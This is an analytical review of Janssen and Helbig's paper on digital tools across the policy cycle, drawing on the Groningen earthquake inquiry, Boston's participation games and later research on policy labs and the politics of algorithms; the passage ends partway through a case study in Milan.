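# Janssen and Helbig's "Innovating and changing the policy-cycle": data, algorithms and the work of policy-makers

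## The policy cycle and the digital tools of the early 2010s

*Innovating and changing the policy-cycle* (2018) is a seven-page position paper in the journal *Government Information Quarterly* by Marijn Janssen of Delft University of Technology and Natalie Helbig of the Center for Technology in Government (CTG) in Albany, New York. They argue that open data, sensors, social media, simulations and games now let citizens take part in every stage of policy-making, and that policy-makers must therefore learn to organise and check a process that experts used to dominate.

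This position paper sets out a view and a research agenda, supported by two short case stories, and reports no experiment or survey of its own. In the paper, "policy-makers" are mostly the officials and expert advisers who prepare policy for politicians.

Janssen and Helbig both work on how governments use information technology. Janssen is professor of ICT and Governance at Delft and has more than 600 refereed publications, according to the AMS Institute's profile, *Marijn Janssen*. He has also been co-editor-in-chief of *Government Information Quarterly*, according to an older TU Delft biography, *Marijn Janssen*. Helbig had already examined what government data can and cannot do for computer-aided policy analysis in *Understanding the Value and Limits of Government Information in Policy Informatics* (Helbig, Nakashima and Dawes, 2012). In 2014 Helbig joined the board of the Digital Government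 Society, the field's scholarly association (CTG, *Pardo and Helbig Join Digital Government Society Board of Directors*, 2014).

### The policy cycle and its critics

The policy cycle is a model that divides policy-making into stages. Suppose parents report near misses with cars outside a primary school. Somebody has to decide whether the problem is speed, bad parking or the lack of a crossing (problem definition). A petition and a story in the local paper bring it to the town council's attention (agenda-setting). Officials compare a lower speed limit, speed bumps and a crossing guard (formulation), the council votes for the bumps (adoption), and a contractor builds them (implementation). A year later, officials measure speeds and count accidents again (evaluation). If they find that the fast traffic has moved one street over, the cycle starts again with this new problem. Janssen and Helbig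 regard most descriptions of the policy process as some combination of these six stages.

Teaching material tends to credit the model to the American political scientist Harold Lasswell. The University of Auckland, for one, has Lasswell outlining the cycle in 1956, with seven stages. Weible, Cairney and Yordy (2022), in *A Diamond in the Rough*, call this history partly a myth. Lasswell's list of 1956 contained seven "decision functions", which are jobs that every government performs in some way:

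- intelligence, or gathering information and planning
- recommending, or pressing the government towards a decision
- prescribing, or enacting the policy
- invoking, or setting up the administration and assigning enforcement
- applying, or carrying the policy out
- appraisal
- termination

In their reading, Lasswell assumed no order among these functions. Several bodies, some outside government, could perform the same function. Charles Jones adapted the list in 1970 and coined the term "policy cycle". In 1974 Lasswell's student Garry Brewer relabelled the functions as six phases that a programme passes through over time, and textbooks then organised their chapters around the phases. Lasswell was partly to blame for this shift, since by 1971 he had begun to describe the functions as a sequence.

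Political scientists have had doubts about the policy cycle for decades. Weible and colleagues list the standard complaints, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith set out in 1993. The cycle has no causal mechanism to explain why a problem moves from one stage to the next, or why most problems never do, so it yields no testable hypotheses. It also describes real cases badly and presents policy-making from the top down.

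Practitioners are more critical of the policy cycle. *Policy Making in the Real World* (Hallsworth, Parker and Rutter, 2011), a report for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, draws on interviews with 50 senior British civil servants and 20 former ministers. Nearly every interviewee dismissed policy cycles such as the Treasury's ROAMEF as unrealistic. Solutions often emerge with the problem or before it, as when a minister has already settled on a plan. Events and the pursuit of headlines disrupt the order of the stages. Policies have diffuse effects that are slow to appear, and evaluations are often published after the government has replaced the policy they assess. One civil servant said that doing everything the guidance asks takes more than a week, "but ministers want policies tomorrow". This evidence comes from one country and one period, but the Institute for Government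 (2025) finds that Brexit, the pandemic and geopolitical shocks have since made rapid policy-making normal there.

The cycle still has a more modest use. In a call for a conference panel, the International Political Science Association treats it as an established heuristic that separates the parts of an overly complex process so that researchers can study each with its own theory. The association concedes that the stages can be hard to identify in actual cases. Janssen and Helbig use the cycle in roughly this way. They call policy-making interactive and full of iterations, and they use the stages to label the points where a digital tool can enter. The stages can serve as labels without a fixed order, but advice on when to consult people depends on one. For example, if a councillor promised the speed bumps before anybody had measured a car's speed, an online consultation about the options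 comes too late to matter.

### The modelling cycle

Janssen and Helbig compare the policy cycle with a second cycle, in which analysts build and use a computer simulation. They take this second cycle from a standard simulation textbook by Law and Kelton. The same school street example makes its steps easier to follow.

1. **Problem definition.** The analyst turns the worry into a question that a model can answer: will speed bumps push traffic into the parallel street?
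2. **Conceptualisation.** The analyst decides what the model has to contain, perhaps a few streets, the cars that use them at different hours, and a rule by which drivers pick the quickest route.
3. **Data collection.** Someone counts cars and times journeys.
4. **Verification and validation.** Verification asks whether the program does what its designer intended. Validation asks whether the model resembles the world, for instance whether it reproduces today's traffic before anyone uses it to predict next year's.
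5. **Experiments.** The analyst runs "what-if" analyses: what if the council builds the bumps, closes the street at school hours, or does both?

Janssen and Helbig argue that policy-makers need simulation because the parts of a social system interact in nonlinear ways, so effects are out of proportion to their causes. A road, for example, may absorb extra cars for years and then jam when a few more arrive. People who reason from past experience will tend to miss such a turning point, but a simulation might show it in advance.

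But Janssen and Helbig also describe many policy problems as "wicked", a term from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber for problems that have no single best answer. A model can estimate how many minutes each option would delay drivers, but a council must still decide how many minutes a safer crossing is worth. The model's results also depend on choices in the second step that a layperson rarely sees, such as the rule for how drivers pick a route. Someone therefore has to check the model, and Janssen and Helbig give that task to policy-makers.

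### Five developments

The paper starts from four technical developments and one political one. Its figures date from 2010 to early 2014 and describe only that period. Janssen and Helbig reject technological determinism, the view that technology by itself dictates social change. They hold that people shape the tools and the policy process, and that the tools shape them in turn.

**Mobile devices and social media** come first. According to the Pew Research Center surveys that Janssen and Helbig cite, 91% of American adults then had a mobile phone and 56% had a smartphone. Facebook had 1.23 billion users in 2013, 170 million more than a year earlier, and half of its adult users had over 200 friends. Governments were more hesitant. In a 2010 survey by NASCIO, the association of American states' chief information officers, 23% of states said they were going "full-speed ahead" with social media,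 49% were cautious, and 26% had barely started.

These numbers count devices, accounts and intentions. They show that officials could reach citizens cheaply, but they are little evidence that citizens influenced officials. At the time of the NASCIO survey, most governments used social media to push out announcements. Janssen and Helbig cite the public management scholar Ines Mergel, who found it unclear how governments processed what citizens sent them, or whether they acted on it.

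**Open and big data** are the second development. Governments had released data for decades, but according to Janssen and Helbig, the political will to open it in machine-readable form, with few restrictions on reuse, was new. Outsiders can then analyse the data and use the results to argue for or against a policy. Their example is Open Spending, a Dutch website that publishes public spending data. In the school street, parents could download the accident records and challenge the council's account of the danger.

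Janssen and Helbig see two complications. Most citizens lack the time and skill for such work, so intermediaries will do it for them, some as a business. Those with the most resources can also use the same data for lobbying, which would make the already powerful more so. Janssen and Helbig give big data less attention. They never define the term and mainly discuss one source of it, the Internet of Things, which is the network of connected devices, including smartphones, whose sensors continuously produce measurements. Their example is a set of vibration sensors in Dutch homes near a gas field.

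**Crowdsourcing** has the most fully documented example, Peer-to-Patent. Inventors can patent only what is new, so patent examiners must search for "prior art", earlier patents and publications that would show an invention is not new. Examiners had between eight and 25 hours for a whole application. The legal scholar Beth Noveck proposed that volunteers with technical knowledge help, and in June 2007 the US patent office and New York Law School began a pilot. Applicants in software, computing and business methods could enter their applications in return for early examination. Members of the public submitted and discussed prior art on a website, which passed it to the examiner before the first decision.

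Janssen and Helbig describe the scheme in the present tense and quote its website on combining open participation with effective administration, but the patent office had dropped the pilot in 2011. A later evaluation, Mitra-Kahn and Kim's *The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination*, was unfavourable. It compared the 225 applications in the pilot with 580 others from the same classes of technology and followed nearly all of them to their final outcome. Because applicants chose whether to join, a simple comparison could mislead, so the two economists based their estimate on differences in the delay between filing and publication. These differences affected eligibility and often reflected missing paperwork.

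Participation slightly lowered the chance that the office would allow a patent, as intended. It also doubled the examiners' search effort after the first decision and led applicants to request continued examination more often. Among the applications in the pilot, additional prior art from volunteers changed none of the measured outcomes. Mitra-Kahn and Kim found insufficient evidence of a net benefit. The evidence comes from one pilot in a few technical fields, and the estimate depends on the filing delay having no other link to an application's outcome. Still, the finding makes the pilot weaker evidence that crowds improve decisions. It fits better with Janssen and Helbig's other claim, that outside contributions create new work for the officials who receive them.

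To describe the wider change they borrow a typology from Dennis Linders, who wrote in 2012 of a move from "e-government" to "we-government", in which the state treats citizens as partners in producing public services instead of as customers. Linders distinguishes three kinds of co-production:

| Kind | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen sourcing | Citizens give government opinions and ideas | Residents comment on a neighbourhood plan |
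| Government as a platform | Government gives citizens information, and sometimes a nudge, for their own decisions | An agency alerts people to health risks or to benefits they qualify for |
| Do-it-yourself government | Citizens organise themselves, with little or no part for government | Householders set up their own network of earthquake sensors |

Janssen and Helbig interpret all three as shifting power from bureaucracy towards citizens. That interpretation seems hasty for the second kind, where the agency keeps the data and decides whom to alert.

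Janssen and Helbig's example of **visualisation and gaming** is *SimCity 2000*, in which the player runs a city and plans its growth. They say it was the world's best-selling video game in 1994. They expect such games to make it easier to take part in policy-making, because residents can try out a plan on a screen without reading a technical report. Officials can collect players' opinions during the game, and players who have seen the trade-offs may find the eventual decision more legitimate. The game's sales show that people enjoy planning imaginary cities, but they may not want to do it for a real council. Janssen and Helbig admit that it is unclear whether people want to be involved.

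The last development is **political will**. The European Union adopted a directive on the reuse of public sector information in 2003, and President Obama issued a memorandum on transparency and open government in 2009. Both rest on the idea that a government accountable to its citizens should let them see what it does. This development overlaps with the others. Noveck went on to found the White House Open Government Initiative, according to The GovLab, the research centre that Noveck directs. Mitra-Kahn and Kim note that people often held up Peer-to-Patent as a model of Obama's policy. Part of the momentum that Janssen and Helbig observed came from a fairly small circle of reformers and from governments in office at the time.

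### Dates and vocabulary

Janssen and Helbig's paper is dated 2018, but *Government Information Quarterly* received the manuscript on 8 May 2014, accepted a revised version on 26 November 2015 and put it online on 29 January 2016. Janssen and Helbig acknowledge support from ICEGOV, the International Conference on Theory and Practice of Electronic Governance, whose 2012 meeting Helbig had helped CTG to host in Albany. They also thank the US National Science Foundation and eGovPolinet, a European Union project to build a research community around digital governance and policy modelling. The link to eGovPolinet may explain why the paper includes a simulation cycle alongside the policy cycle.

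The paper's vocabulary also belongs to the earlier date. Janssen and Helbig write of "big data", "advanced analytics" and "data mining", but never use the words "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" in the running text. That was normal for the journal. In *Reflections on the nature of digital government research* (2025), by Janssen, Zhang and colleagues, Hans Jochen Scholl counts social media and big data among the journal's major topics from 2010 to 2016, and artificial intelligence among those since 2017. By the time the paper appeared in print, the journal's contributors had begun to write about artificial intelligence, which Janssen and Helbig had not discussed.

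## What the paper argued: two cases, five stages and new roles

Janssen and Helbig base their argument on two cases. In one, people who live above a Dutch gas field measure earthquakes with their own sensors. In the other, Boston residents discuss the future of their neighbourhood through a video game. Janssen and Helbig then match digital tools to the stages of the policy cycle and describe new roles for policy-makers.

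### Earthquakes above a gas field

Gas extraction in Groningen, a province in the north of the Netherlands, makes the ground sink and causes shallow earthquakes. According to Janssen and Helbig, residents complained for several years while politicians and officials first denied the evidence and then ignored it. Officials relied on their own agencies' data, which did not cover the effects on homes.

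Residents collected their own data in two ways. A company called Omnidots sold subscriptions to a vibration sensor, with a website that showed the readings as graphs. In a separate network, people bought a seismometer and fixed it to a wall at home. It recorded each tremor, the tremor's direction and whether the wall had started to lean. The network put the readings on a map.

As a result, Janssen and Helbig write, the earthquakes reached the political agenda. The government set aside a large budget for damage and later reduced gas extraction in parts of the field, but residents remained dissatisfied. Officials had focused on repair costs, while residents mainly feared the earthquakes and felt the government treated them unfairly, since none of the billions in yearly gas profits came back to the region.

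The paper gives little support for the causal claim. Janssen and Helbig do not say when the events happened, how many sensors there were, or how they gathered the story. Without dates, a reader cannot tell whether the sensors came before or after officials started to pay attention.

A parliamentary inquiry has since reconstructed the decisions in detail. The House of Representatives set up the committee in February 2021 and received its report two years later, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Background information on the parliamentary committee of inquiry*. The report, *Groningers before Gas*, by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, draws on 69 public hearings and more than 600,000 documents. It gives this order of events:

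| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The gas company NAM, owned by Shell and ExxonMobil, accepts that extraction causes earthquakes |
| 2009 | Residents found an interest group, the Groninger Bodem Beweging |
| August 2012 | The strongest earthquake so far, of magnitude 3.6, hits Huizinge |
| January 2013 | The mining regulator advises the government to cut production as quickly as is realistic |
| 2013 | Production reaches a record 54 billion cubic metres |
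| 2014 | The cabinet starts to lower production in steps |
| November 2015 | The Council of State, the highest administrative court, rules against the minister's production plan |
| 2017 | A court calls for an investigation into NAM's criminal liability |
| 2018 | After an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 at Zeerijp, the cabinet decides to end extraction by 2030 |
| 2019 | After another of the same strength, the cabinet brings the date forward to 2022, except for extremely cold winters |

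By the time the committee reported, the cabinet had promised to close the field in 2023 or, at the latest, 2024.

The committee credits the regulator with putting production cuts on the political agenda five months after the Huizinge earthquake. It attributes the later decision to scale down production to the regulator's advice, public pressure from the region and court judgments, and does not list residents' measurements among the causes. Even the regulator's warning that stronger earthquakes might kill people did not lower production in 2013, so readings from household sensors probably had little effect by themselves.

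Still, the sensors recorded how hard the ground shook at the surface, which official data lacked. This shaking predicts damage better than magnitude does, but for a long time no network measured it. Groningen's earthquakes are shallow and its soil is soft, so the earthquake at Huizinge shook the ground as hard as the much stronger magnitude 5.8 earthquake at Roermond in 1992. Outsiders had also been right before. When geographer Meent van der Sluis linked a 1986 earthquake to gas extraction, NAM's spokesman dismissed this as a fairy tale, and official confirmation took seven years. The sensors may therefore have strengthened the public pressure that the committee describes, but so did thousands of damage claims a year and a widely viewed video of soup tins falling off supermarket shelves.

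Residents influenced policy more clearly through the courts. Local authorities and interest groups appealed against the minister's production decisions, and the Council of State lowered the permitted amount. Interest groups also obtained the ruling on criminal liability, which the committee calls a "game changer" because Shell and ExxonMobil no longer wanted NAM to answer for the consequences of extraction. Most of this happened after Janssen and Helbig wrote their account. These events support their broad point that people outside government can change a policy, although lawsuits had more influence than data.

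### A planning game in Boston

The second case concerns the Mayor's Office of New Urban Mechanics, a unit of Boston's city government that ran experiments in public participation. One of these was Participatory Chinatown, a game about a 46-acre immigrant neighbourhood that draws up a new master plan every ten years. Eric Gordon, a professor at Emerson College, developed it with the software company Muzzy Lane, a local community group and $170,000 from the MacArthur Foundation, according to The Architect's Newspaper's *Boston's Chinatown Goes Sim City* (2010).

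On 3 May 2010, 48 people came to a community centre to play a game set in a virtual Chinatown. There were so many that they had to share laptops in teams. The City of Boston's *Participatory Chinatown* describes how they took on the roles of 15 fictional residents. One was Joe Wong, a father of four with limited English who had arrived from China 15 years earlier and was looking for a new job. Players walked their character through the neighbourhood to find a job, a home or a place to socialise.

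In the second half they played as themselves. Um (2013) recounts in *Participatory Chinatown (Boston, 2010)* that they ranked values for the neighbourhood's future, walked through models of proposed developments and typed in comments. The game worked in English and Chinese, and local teenagers helped people with the technology. Um says about 450 people took part in the whole process and their average age was 30, unusually young for a planning meeting there.

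The comments went to the committee preparing the 2010 master plan, and Um expected the plan to include them. The city lists enthusiastic players and a variety of opinions as results. In Emerson College's *About the Project*, the designers report a positive effect on how players imagined the possibilities for the neighbourhood. Neither the city nor the designers name a decision that the game changed. The game also came late, since the five public meetings about the plan had run from July 2009 to June 2010.

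In *Playing with empathy*, Gordon himself, writing with Schirra (2011), concludes that emotional engagement with a character or a place "does not easily translate" into rational decision-making. A player who has struggled to find work as Joe Wong may sympathise with immigrants but still have no view on which site should hold offices and which flats.

Janssen and Helbig add that few of Chinatown's earlier planning rounds had involved residents. According to the *Chinatown Master Plan 2020* from the Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional agency, however, the first plan, from 1990, grew out of residents' own concerns. For the 2020 plan, a committee of residents and community organisations oversaw goals based on meetings and workshops.

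Participatory Chinatown evolved into Community PlanIt, an online game that lasts several weeks. Players answer questions about a local plan and see other people's answers only after giving their own. They earn points for answering and commenting, and spend them on values such as walkability, so the most active players have the most say. In *Playful Civic Learning*, Gordon and Baldwin-Philippi (2014) studied two rounds of the game. In Boston, 451 people registered for a game about how the school district should rate its schools. In Detroit, 1,043 registered for one about the city's development over the next 50 years.

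Gordon and Baldwin-Philippi interviewed 27 adult players, held focus groups with about 50 pupils in Detroit and observed six pupils in Boston. Many players said they had considered opinions new to them. They also gained what the researchers call "lateral trust", or trust in other players and in local groups. Few trusted the school district or the city to act on the results.

These findings about participants come from volunteers whom the game's own designers interviewed soon after play. Women made up 73% of the interviewees but only about half of the players. The study has no comparison group of people who attended ordinary meetings.

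There is less evidence of effects on policy. Detroit's planners used data from the game, and their final report mentions it 22 times, which suggests that someone read the contributions. But this does not show which choices would have been different without them, and Gordon and Baldwin-Philippi leave effects on institutions to future research.

The game attracted young people, whom planners usually miss, but its players did not reflect the city's racial makeup. Black residents made up 83% of Detroit's population but 31% of the players, while white residents made up 11% of the population and 33% of the players. This mismatch matters because the designers meant the final distribution of points to represent the community's general sentiment.

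### Digital tools for five stages

Janssen and Helbig summarise the possibilities in a table, which assigns tools to stages of the policy cycle. In simplified form it looks like this:

| Stage | Tools | Expected change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition and agenda-setting | Sensors and other data from citizens or businesses | Citizens identify problems and petition for action | Earthquake sensors in Groningen |
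| Policy development | Simulations, serious games, crowdsourcing, co-creation | Citizens contribute ideas, understand the options and help to select them | An energy policy game, the Energy Transition Model |
| Implementation | Collaboration between the public and private sectors | Governments, citizens and businesses create solutions together | BUUV, a website for help between neighbours |
| Enforcement | Cameras, smartphones, sensors | Citizens and businesses monitor with technology | An overview of camera surveillance in cities |
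| Evaluation | Dashboards, online reports, simulations run in advance | Citizens assess policies and propose action | Open Spending, the Dutch public spending site |

"Serious games" are games with a purpose beyond entertainment, and co-creation means that governments, citizens and businesses develop or carry out a policy together. The last row leads back to the first, because a citizen who finds waste in the spending data can demand that politicians deal with it.

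The five stages in the table differ from the six that Janssen and Helbig list elsewhere in the paper. The table merges problem definition with agenda-setting, adds enforcement and leaves out adoption, the stage at which politicians decide. Citizens may help to select options during policy development, but the table includes no requirement that a council or minister follow them. This omission matters in Groningen, where residents and the regulator had made their case by early 2013 and the minister still chose not to cut production.

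Enforcement is the least developed stage. Janssen and Helbig do not discuss it outside the table, and the example leaves open whether citizens are helping the authorities to enforce rules or scrutinising the authorities' cameras. Elsewhere they warn that analysing people's contributions should not make them feel constantly watched. Relying on neighbours with smartphones to report offences could easily have that effect.

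Only the Groningen example comes with an account of what happened. The other four consist of a web address and a short description, which show that a tool existed at each stage but give little evidence of whether it worked. The table leaves out the Boston games, which would fit under policy development.

### New roles for policy-makers

If citizens supply data, ideas and opinions, the work of policy-makers changes. Janssen and Helbig write that officials should support the discovery of solutions instead of providing them. In the body of the paper they name "at least two" new roles, orchestration and quality assurance, and then add aggregating and reporting. In the conclusion they list four: engaging, quality assurance, aggregation and reporting. The tasks are nearly the same in both places, but in the conclusion orchestration is the general name for the job, and engaging people, which was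 part of orchestration, is a separate role.

**Orchestration** means coordinating the people and tasks in a policy process. In the school street example from the previous section, an orchestrator would bring together parents, drivers and people from the parallel street, and make sure the traffic counts were ready before anyone had to choose between speed bumps and a crossing guard.

**Quality assurance** means checking that the engagement is meaningful, the process is legitimate and the data is usable. It includes testing arguments, calculations and simulation models. For example, someone has to notice if parents count cars only on rainy mornings, when more people drive.

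**Aggregating and reporting** means turning many contributions into something a council can use. Four hundred comments about the street might become a two-page memo. Janssen and Helbig say that conclusions and recommendations must then come from either policy-makers or an online vote. Whoever writes the memo has a good deal of influence, because most councillors will never read the comments.

The Groningen inquiry documented a serious failure of quality assurance. In 2004 the Dutch meteorological institute estimated an 84% probability that the strongest possible earthquake there would not exceed magnitude 3.9. Decision-makers treated 3.9 as an absolute limit for years, and a director of NAM told the committee of inquiry that he had understood it that way. After the Huizinge earthquake, two employees of the regulator reanalysed the earthquakes from the Groningen field alone. They concluded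 that stronger ones were possible and that the data were too limited to set any maximum. The check depended on someone reading the estimate properly and having a reason to question it, and it required no new technology.

Janssen and Helbig expect policy-makers to need new training, with new curricula and textbooks. They should know:

- what computational methods can and cannot do
- whether a policy model is valid
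- how to use big and open data
- how to bring such tools into public debate
- what the various groups affected by a policy want and need, and how they behave

This is a lot to ask of one person. Of the few civil servants who handled the Groningen field between 2010 and 2020, only one had the geological background to assess technical reports properly. A team could divide the work, but its members would still need to understand one another well enough to see when a model's limits affect a political choice.

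### Can an orchestrator be neutral?

Janssen and Helbig write that policy-makers can orchestrate only if they can take "a neutral and independent role". They do not say how a government would meet this condition, which would be difficult in their own Dutch case. The state took in a total of 15.3 billion euros from gas in 2013. The Ministry of Economic Affairs made energy policy, represented the state in its partnership with Shell and ExxonMobil, and was responsible for the safety of the people above the gas field.

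The committee of inquiry found that these interests affected how officials handled information. In late 2012 the gas sales company GasTerra told the ministry that extraction could fall by 20 billion cubic metres a year without endangering supply. Officials did not tell the minister, Henk Kamp, who decided in January 2013 to order more research instead of a cut. A year later Kamp proposed a limit of 40 billion cubic metres. The finance minister wanted a higher limit for budget reasons, and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion.

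An attempt to bring everyone together also failed. In 2014 the authorities, NAM and civil society groups began to meet at a Dialogue Table, which looks much like the orchestration that Janssen and Helbig recommend, but the civil society groups had little influence over the process. The provincial government did not consult the other participants about an important study of how many houses needed reinforcement. National and regional authorities also made a supplementary agreement in 2015 without submitting it to the Dialogue Table.

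On a more modest reading of the condition, officials can have an interest in the outcome and still run a fair process if others can inspect the data and challenge the conclusions. In Groningen, however, much of the information was secret. The 1963 partnership agreement became public only in 2018, after a resident found it in the National Archives.

Another solution is to give the role to a separate body. The regulator took its independence so seriously that its former head, Harry van der Meijden, did not want to know how much gas the country needed, in case the figure influenced his safety advice. But the regulator could only advise, and the minister did not follow its advice in 2013. The Council of State was also independent, and it could overrule the minister. Someone who organises a policy process may therefore need some authority over the participants as well as neutrality, and Janssen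 and Helbig do not discuss where that authority would come from.

Janssen and Helbig also propose tasks that are hard to reconcile with a neutral role. They suggest that simulations could nudge citizens towards better behaviour, for example by showing the disastrous results of drinking and driving too fast. Few people would object to that example, but in a dispute over gas or housing, an official who uses a simulation to change people's behaviour has taken a side.

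### The authors' own doubts

Janssen and Helbig acknowledge many of the weaknesses. Besides the use of open data for lobbying and citizens' unwillingness to take part, they note that participation takes skill, time and money. Few of the tools are mature, and most developers start from a technology instead of a policy problem. There has been little systematic learning about which tools work at which stage, or why.

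A government also cannot simply copy what worked elsewhere. Participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, began in Brazil and spread to many countries, but each country has its own institutions and culture. Janssen and Helbig want richer and poorer countries to learn from each other and ask for research on how to adapt a practice to a new place.

Janssen and Helbig contradict themselves somewhat on power. They write that open data and co-production shift power from government towards citizens, and that aspects of policy-making are "fundamentally changing". Yet they also ask whether the new forms of participation might be symbolic and leave the main power relations intact, and they concede that evidence for either view is lacking. Their two cases fit this concession better than the claim that power is shifting. Players in Boston and Detroit came to trust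 one another more than the institutions that had asked for their opinions, and people in Groningen had their own measurements for years before the gas extraction came close to an end.

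## How researchers used the paper and questioned its assumptions

At least two groups of researchers adapted parts of Janssen and Helbig's paper. One reworked its table of stages, and the other assigned its new roles to a different profession. The most serious challenge to the paper's assumptions came from a group that included two of Janssen's colleagues at Delft and did not cite it.

### Three phases for a policy lab

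In a policy lab, officials, citizens and companies develop policies together and try them out. In 2017 two researchers published a method for running such a lab with new kinds of data, and based much of its structure on Janssen and Helbig's paper. To develop the method, the two researchers reviewed the literature and sorted the innovations they found by stage of the policy cycle. They also held five internal workshops with experts during 2016, and consulted four people from academic institutions and six from national and local government.

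Their method has three phases instead of the five stages in Janssen and Helbig's table. In the first, officials use sensors, social media and search data to spot or predict problems. In the second, they design a policy with citizens and companies, using simulations and games to compare the options. In the third, they evaluate the policy while implementing it, so that they can adjust it in short rounds. In the school street example, the town might lay temporary speed bumps, check the traffic sensor data after a month and move the bumps if necessary, instead of waiting a year to evaluate them.

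The two researchers also turned Janssen and Helbig's examples into a scale of citizen involvement. At the lowest level, citizens supply information about problems. At the middle level, they help to judge the options, most fully in a referendum. This restores the decision stage, which Janssen and Helbig's table leaves out. At the highest level, citizens help to carry out a policy. This level is less convincing, because the researchers call it the most immersive form of co-creation but include camera surveillance, and being filmed does not involve residents in creating anything. Janssen and Helbig had put cameras under enforcement, which seems the better place for them.

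The researchers relied on a 2015 report by Poel and colleagues for evidence of what governments had done. Over half of the cases in that report belonged to the first phase, and fewer belonged to the design phase, where citizens would have a say in the options. Governments mostly used new data to enrich their ordinary statistics. For example, a ministry that adds roadside sensors to its traffic counts gets better counts, but nobody outside the ministry gains any influence. Janssen and Helbig had treated new data and wider participation as parts of one change, but in these cases governments adopted new data largely without widening participation.

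That description dates from 2015, when the method was still a proposal. Its authors had discussed it with experts and asked for real policy experiments to validate it. They also warned that a lab can focus so much on its own open process that it loses sight of whether policies improve.

### Professionals as orchestrators

Janssen and Helbig expect policy-makers to learn orchestration, quality assurance, aggregation and reporting themselves. *The Policy Cycle* (2023), an article from the University for Continuing Education Krems in Austria, cites them for these roles and adds that policy-makers will turn to professionals to design public participation. These professionals plan consultations, choose the methods and often run the meetings.

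The study grew out of a project for the Austrian ministry responsible for the civil service. The ministry invited people from its database of participation experts, and 84 of them, from 51 institutions, took part. Three workshops covered the policy cycle, the design of participation, and methods and tools. The researchers turned the results into a draft policy paper, and 30 practitioners made 170 comments on it online. A fourth workshop moved to Zoom because of the pandemic.

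The article presents Janssen and Helbig's five stages as one version of the policy cycle among others. The workshops used six stages, which included decision-making but not enforcement. Practitioners then listed 27 participation projects and placed them in the cycle. None dealt with agenda-setting alone and only one dealt with evaluation alone, although projects spanning several stages covered both.

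This seems to be only weak evidence against Janssen and Helbig's Groningen case, in which residents with sensors tried to put a problem on the agenda. Of those who registered for the workshops, 61% came from the public sector, and they would naturally think of projects that a public body had organised. Residents who install their own seismometers because the government ignores them probably would not have registered.

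The practitioners noted that organisers often use digital tools only to inform people or survey their opinions. Public bodies also cannot use some of the social networks and messaging services that practitioners commonly work with. Choosing a tool therefore starts with the aim, the stage of the policy cycle and the participants' skills. Janssen and Helbig make a similar point when they complain that developers start from the technology.

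*The Policy Cycle* concludes that practitioners are key stakeholders in participation, which is unsurprising because the workshop participants were practitioners. The study does not compare projects that professionals designed with projects that officials designed alone, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested their framework only once. The study gives good evidence that practitioners have useful experience and will share it, but little evidence that participation goes better, or changes more policies, when they are in charge.

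Janssen and Helbig expect policy-makers to have a long list of skills, and hiring professionals would ease that difficulty. A small town could bring in someone who has run dozens of consultations. But the council would still write the assignment and pay the bill, so people could doubt the consultant's neutrality as much as an official's. And if nobody at the town hall could judge the consultant's traffic model, the council would have to rely on the consultant to check its quality.

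Neither of these works tested whether the roles or stages make policy better. A 2026 article in the same journal by Lnenicka and colleagues, on AI across the policy cycle, does not include Janssen and Helbig's paper among its 105 references. This does not suggest that they rejected the paper, particularly as it does not discuss AI.

### Two views of a decision

Many writers on data in government assume that more data leads to better information, and better information to better decisions. In *Rationality and politics of algorithms*, van der Voort, Klievink and colleagues (2019) object that this leaves out what people in government want and how they deal with one another. Their main example is work by Höchtl and colleagues on big data in the policy cycle. They also name Janssen among the many authors who present decision-making as a sequence of activities, and cite a 2015 chapter by Helbig,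 Klievink and others as an example of the policy cycle. Their objection therefore applies to Janssen and Helbig's paper by extension, and only as far as the paper shares the assumption.

In what they call the rational view, people work through steps towards a common goal. Analysts supply the information decision-makers need, and decision-makers use it. In the political view, the people involved depend on one another but have goals of their own, and nobody can simply impose a solution. A minister may request a report that nobody will read, because not requesting one would look irresponsible. Or the minister may seek evidence to support a decision already made.

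Analysts and decision-makers also approach information differently. An analyst tends to want more sources, since variety improves the picture, and sees the main choices as questions of method. A decision-maker already has more information than anyone can absorb and must select from it, often by weighing values such as safety and cost. Van der Voort and colleagues combine these distinctions into four theses about what big data makes possible:

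| | For analysts | For decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational view** | *Information optimisation*: they can supply better information | *Decision optimisation*: they can absorb that information better |
| **Political view** | *Politics of algorithms*: they can influence the outcome through technical choices that others do not see | *Information market*: they can pick the sources that suit them |

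An algorithm here is the set of rules a computer uses to turn data into a result. Such rules can involve politics without anybody intending it, as Irish land-use data show. Ireland had 88 planning authorities, each with its own system for classifying land. To combine their data, somebody has to choose one system over the others, and a field that one council counts as a building site may then become farmland on the national map. The analyst who makes that choice may regard it as routine data cleaning, and the minister who uses the map may never hear of it.

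### A crime map in Tilburg

Van der Voort and colleagues explored the theses in two cities. Tilburg, in the south of the Netherlands, wanted to reduce burglary, robbery and theft without spending more on public safety. It combined police records with its own data, such as house prices and truancy, and displayed the results on a dashboard. Users could click on a neighbourhood to see where crimes had happened, how the offenders had worked and what they had stolen. They could also see the postcodes of the city's "top 100" known criminals.

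The researchers interviewed two people involved in the project, one of them twice. They also exchanged e-mails with the data analyst and read the project's documents. One interviewee said the city had previously used a "scattergun approach" and could now target particular places. This supports the two rational theses, although the case study does not establish whether the dashboard itself reduced crime.

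The same interviewee described showing the dashboard to the mayor, the police chief and the public prosecutor, who together decide on public safety. The interviewee told them, "if we want to score on street robberies, we need to push here", then asked for more money and staff. The researchers see a risk that decision-makers end up pushing a button when an analyst tells them to. That reading goes a little far, since officials asked for staff long before they had dashboards, and the mayor could refuse.

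The mayor sometimes set priorities that did not come from the dashboard. Residents might feel unsafe in a street with few recorded crimes, and the mayor could give their fear more weight than the figures. Such a decision need not be irrational or self-interested. In Groningen, too, fear mattered more to residents than the damage officials could measure.

### Making Milan look international

The case in Milan was openly political. Before a mayoral election, a non-profit association wanted to know how international the city was, to stimulate public debate. Engineers, statisticians and designers collected census figures, mobile phone data and posts from Twitter, Instagram and Foursquare. One of the researchers mediated between these analysts and the association's leader, and observed 43 meetings averaging three hours each.

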